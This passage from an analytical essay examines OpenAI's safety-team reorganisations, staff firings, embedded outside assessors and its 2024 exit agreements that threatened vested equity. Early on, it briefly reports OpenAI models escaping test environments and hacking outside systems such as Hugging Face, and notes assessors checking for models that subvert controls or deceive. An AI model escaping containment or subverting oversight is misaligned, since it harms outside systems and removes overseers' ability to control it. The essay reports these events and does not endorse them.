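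| Safety Systems | Model alignment and safety evaluations | Put it under a joint head of research and safety in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Split it up in August 2026 |

OpenAI's case for these mergers is better than the table suggests. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about launches. Safety researchers who see a model only when it is nearly finished can object to it, but they can do little about how the company trained it. Two weeks after Superalignment closed, Holmes had suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that a merger could help, while thinking critics had good reason to be sceptical.

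Experienced safety staff kept leaving, though, which one would not expect if integration had given them more influence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed among those leaving Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. At about the same time, it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. That doesn't prove the reorganisation caused the escape, but the Preparedness team existed to anticipate such events, and OpenAI broke up the team within weeks.

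In early October the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator auditing the incident. Forlini (2026) set out the competing accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the permissions for recruiting and failed to remove them when she asked.

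OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a public statement in which the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three former employees also said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors.

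### Outside assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, including during training and internal use at OpenAI. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception.

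Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors also had to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company had not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees.

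OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that the company had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but wrote that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

The programme still brings more outside scrutiny than Superalignment did, and assessors with the right to publish could help OpenAI produce the convincing evidence it promised in 2023. But the assessors mostly examine the company's work, and they can't replace the researchers who left or provide compute for trying new methods. The programme therefore addresses only part of Leike's complaint.

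### Motives and the trial

OpenAI's leaders may have let a research group run short of resources because they distrusted its head, because they thought its work was premature, or because a product needed the same chips. The record of resources doesn't show which. In spring 2026, several of the people involved testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Last Week in AI covered the trial in #245. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so testimony on safety was rather piecemeal.

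Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products while she worked there. According to Piedmont Exedra, she left after her team closed because she saw no opening at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do. Her testimony supports Leike with evidence from a different team and a later date, although the account of it places the end of Superalignment several months too late.

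Sutskever's evidence was more helpful to Purcell. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering proof of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The breach between him and Altman was therefore real, and older than the board crisis. He said he supported Altman's removal because executives could not do great things without correct information, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also said that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He had a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, so he had little to gain from making it look bad.

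Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. He also said the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, was funding research on "resilience", meaning ways to protect people as AI advances, according to The Mendocino Voice. Sutskever agreed that a for-profit had been the consensus way forward. Altman may be sincere, and the need for money explains why OpenAI needed products, but it doesn't explain how he divided the compute once the money arrived. The safety team could lose out to product launches even if nobody decided that safety mattered less.

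The two leaders of Superalignment probably left for different reasons. In an October 2025 deposition reported by Calcalist, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His company, Safe Superintelligence, which had launched by episode #171 of the podcast, said it would have one goal and one product, safe superintelligence, and would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. It has since raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Leike was not on the board and had no vote on Altman, so the feud explains his resignation less well. When he joined Anthropic, he said he would continue the superalignment mission there through scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, so he was evidently still interested in the research but no longer confident that he could do it at OpenAI.

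## The exit agreements and what OpenAI's leaders knew

On 17 May, Leike explained in a public thread why he had left OpenAI. Many people who left before him had signed a contract that forbade them to criticise the company or even mention that the contract existed. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the terms the same day. Five days later Vox, the news site she wrote for, published company documents that made it harder to believe Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the terms.

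### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity units that vested on a schedule. Staff assumed that vested units were theirs for good, like salary already paid. But OpenAI was a private company, so holders could not sell their units on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged.

The leaked documents and emails show how OpenAI used this when someone left:

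1. The employee received a separation letter. Anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".
2. OpenAI supplied the release as part of a longer contract. By signing it, the employee also promised never to criticise the company, and to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", a phrase reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong.
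3. The real deadline could be much shorter. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when people asked for more time to get advice, OpenAI's representatives reminded them that not signing could affect their equity.
4. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. So could anyone who signed and later broke the promise.

One employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them.

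Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign such a contract, but OpenAI offered only the equity that its staff had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI said its authority came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled its equity. These contained the 60-day rule, and also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. A court might not have upheld all of this, but few people would want to go to court to find out with most of their savings at stake and a week to decide.

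### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024 and later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the exit agreement. In a *New York Times* story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but that not much changed.

Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million. He had earlier put it at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth, in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c. If both figures are right, the family had about $2 million in total, with at most $300,000 of it outside the equity. Both of his figures are rough, since he wrote that he wasn't sure how to value the equity.

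If he signed, he would keep the $1.7 million on paper but could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of his life. If he refused, he expected to lose the money, and though he could then criticise the company, he would still be bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

Kokotajlo was prepared to surrender his equity, which is more accurate than Piper's report that he had to. He left in April, so the 60 days after his departure ended on 31 May at the earliest. Before then, on 18 May, Altman promised that OpenAI would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. If the company kept that promise, Kokotajlo lost nothing, though he did not know that when he made his decision.

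### What the podcast said

In episode #168 of Last Week in AI, Kurenkov said someone had given up a lot of equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement, but he wasn't sure whether it was Leike or someone else (it was Kokotajlo).

Kurenkov also called the contract an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, as Piper did at times. The contract did contain a non-disclosure clause, which protects confidential information, but the term makes the contract sound more ordinary than it was. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion had signed at least three NDAs for OpenAI, including one to attend an event and one to give a talk at its office, and thought them quite reasonable. The commenter found non-disparagement agreements much more troubling because they forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets. Kurenkov described the contract better when he told listeners that people who signed it could never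 say anything disparaging about OpenAI.

He then reported that Altman had denied knowing about the equity clause, but said he was sure Altman had known at least about the NDA. "You would hope so," Purcell replied. He added that Altman couldn't keep saying he hadn't known about things.

Kurenkov was right to separate the threat to equity from the ban on criticism. Altman's denial covered only the threat, although the *Times* later wrote that he was embarrassed not to have known about "the agreements". Vox published documents relevant to his denial on 22 May, and the speakers probably recorded the episode on about 24 May. Neither mentioned the documents, so their doubts seem to have been instinctive.

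The podcast returned to the subject in episode #169 for a little over five minutes. The show notes list the item as "Leaked OpenAI Documents Show Sam Altman Was Clearly Aware of Silencing Former Employees". This looks like the headline of a linked article, so it doesn't reveal whether Kurenkov or anyone else on the show agreed with it.

### Knowing, approving and using

Altman wrote in a post on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

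Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. By his account, the team noticed the provision around the time Kokotajlo left, so Kokotajlo's refusal may have prompted the discovery, though Kwon didn't say so.

Vox then compared these apologies with the signatures.

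| Document | Relevant terms | Signed for OpenAI by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Power to cancel vested equity and to exclude people from tender offers | Sam Altman |
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days or lose vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Silence in return for equity already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

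Altman approved the power to cancel equity, at least formally. All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents are his.

It is harder to say whether Altman knew what he was approving. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and if the provision went back to 2019, it could have looked like routine text. But the holding company existed to handle equity, and the power to cancel that equity appeared in several passages. It would be surprising if nobody had explained this to Altman before he signed. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter he signed stated the threat in a plain sentence.

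The documents contain the least evidence on whether Altman knew how staff were using the clause. Company representatives, not Altman, sent the emails that pressed people to sign, and Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat about tender offers. The incorporation documents required a general release, but a person could read them without learning that the release OpenAI sent out included a lifelong ban on criticism. Altman's statement "I did not know this was happening" might therefore be true if "this" meant the pressure on departing employees, but it is much harder to believe if he meant the provision itself, which is how most readers would have taken it.

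When Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not explain. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted his signatures.

The company's other defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. That may well be true, and Vox reported no case in which it had. But the company doesn't have to carry out a threat that persuades people to sign, and most of the former employees in Vox's account did sign.

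Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, made a more direct accusation in a declaration submitted in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). People usually take more care with a court filing than with a post on X. But Markov worked for a rival, and showing that Altman lied would require evidence of what Altman knew at the time.

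The #169 headline's "clearly aware" is therefore too strong. Gizmodo more carefully wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Altman probably knew that OpenAI could cancel vested equity, and he was certainly responsible for it. There is no comparable evidence that he ordered anyone to use that power to silence critics.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its position over five days. On 17 May a spokesperson told Piper that the company would not cancel the equity of people who refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman invited worried former employees to contact him individually, which put the burden on people who had reason to be nervous about approaching the company.

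OpenAI went much further in its statement of 22 May. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, release former employees from the old ones, and tell them so. It made an exception for mutual clauses, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. On tender offers, it said only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Vox wanted a firm commitment that nobody would be excluded from the offers for criticising the company or refusing to sign.

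One former employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noticed that the release let them criticise OpenAI but still seemed to bar them from acknowledging the agreement. They couldn't safely say that OpenAI had released them, so they wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask.

### Regulators and whistleblower law

In July the dispute widened to include what OpenAI staff could tell the government. Anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and a letter sent on their behalf on 1 July asked its chair to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns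 with regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI had made staff waive federal rights. They also wanted the SEC to check what the company had done to fix the problem.

This charge is more serious in one respect, because a company that obstructs reports to a regulator may be breaking the law as well as protecting its reputation from public criticism. The letter was an allegation, though, and did not establish that OpenAI had broken any rule.

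Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received a copy, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. A separate letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20 percent compute promise, which had also been disputed in May.

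Last Week in AI's hosts recorded episode #174, *Odyssey Text-to-Video, Groq LLM Engine, OpenAI Security Issues* (2024), on 14 July, the day after *The Washington Post* broke the news of the complaint. The episode's policy section did not cover the story, though Harris repeated his criticism of OpenAI's internal hotline there.

Legislators have since acted on part of the problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop staff who work on safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and from retaliating against them. Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and a banner on Whistleblower Network News's website urges readers to demand that Congress pass it. Both measures mainly protect reports to officials or inside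 a company. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and OpenAI changed its terms because of press coverage and his colleagues' anger, not because of any statute.

### What the silence of former staff was worth

People's silence is evidence that they are content only if unhappy people would have spoken. Suppose ten people leave a company and five have serious complaints. If four of those five speak out, six people stay silent and only one of them is unhappy. If a contract silences all but one of the five, nine people stay silent and four of them are unhappy, so an outsider learns very little from any one person's silence.

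That weakens Kurenkov's relaxed reading in #167, where he saw "no big drama" in the friendly goodbyes. He could not have known about the terms, because he and Liu recorded the episode before Piper revealed them. The terms also affect how much anyone should infer from the quiet departures of safety researchers over the previous months.

Piper went too far when she treated Leike's two-word resignation as an example of what the contract did to people. He published a long, critical thread three days later, while the old terms were still in place. He may not have signed anything yet, or he may have decided to take the risk. Either way, the agreement did not stop him, and he may have had another reason for keeping his first message short.

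Former employees' silence was not a sign of hidden scandal. Some presumably had no complaints, and even Kokotajlo didn't have a list of accusations ready when he refused to sign the exit agreement. Silence became somewhat more informative after OpenAI released people from non-disparagement terms in late May, but they still had confidentiality duties, and many still owned equity that would lose value if the company's reputation suffered.

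That last incentive can exist without a contract. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his equity vested, which takes six months there, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic had not threatened to take back anything he had earned, whereas Kokotajlo had to risk $1.7 million that was already his.
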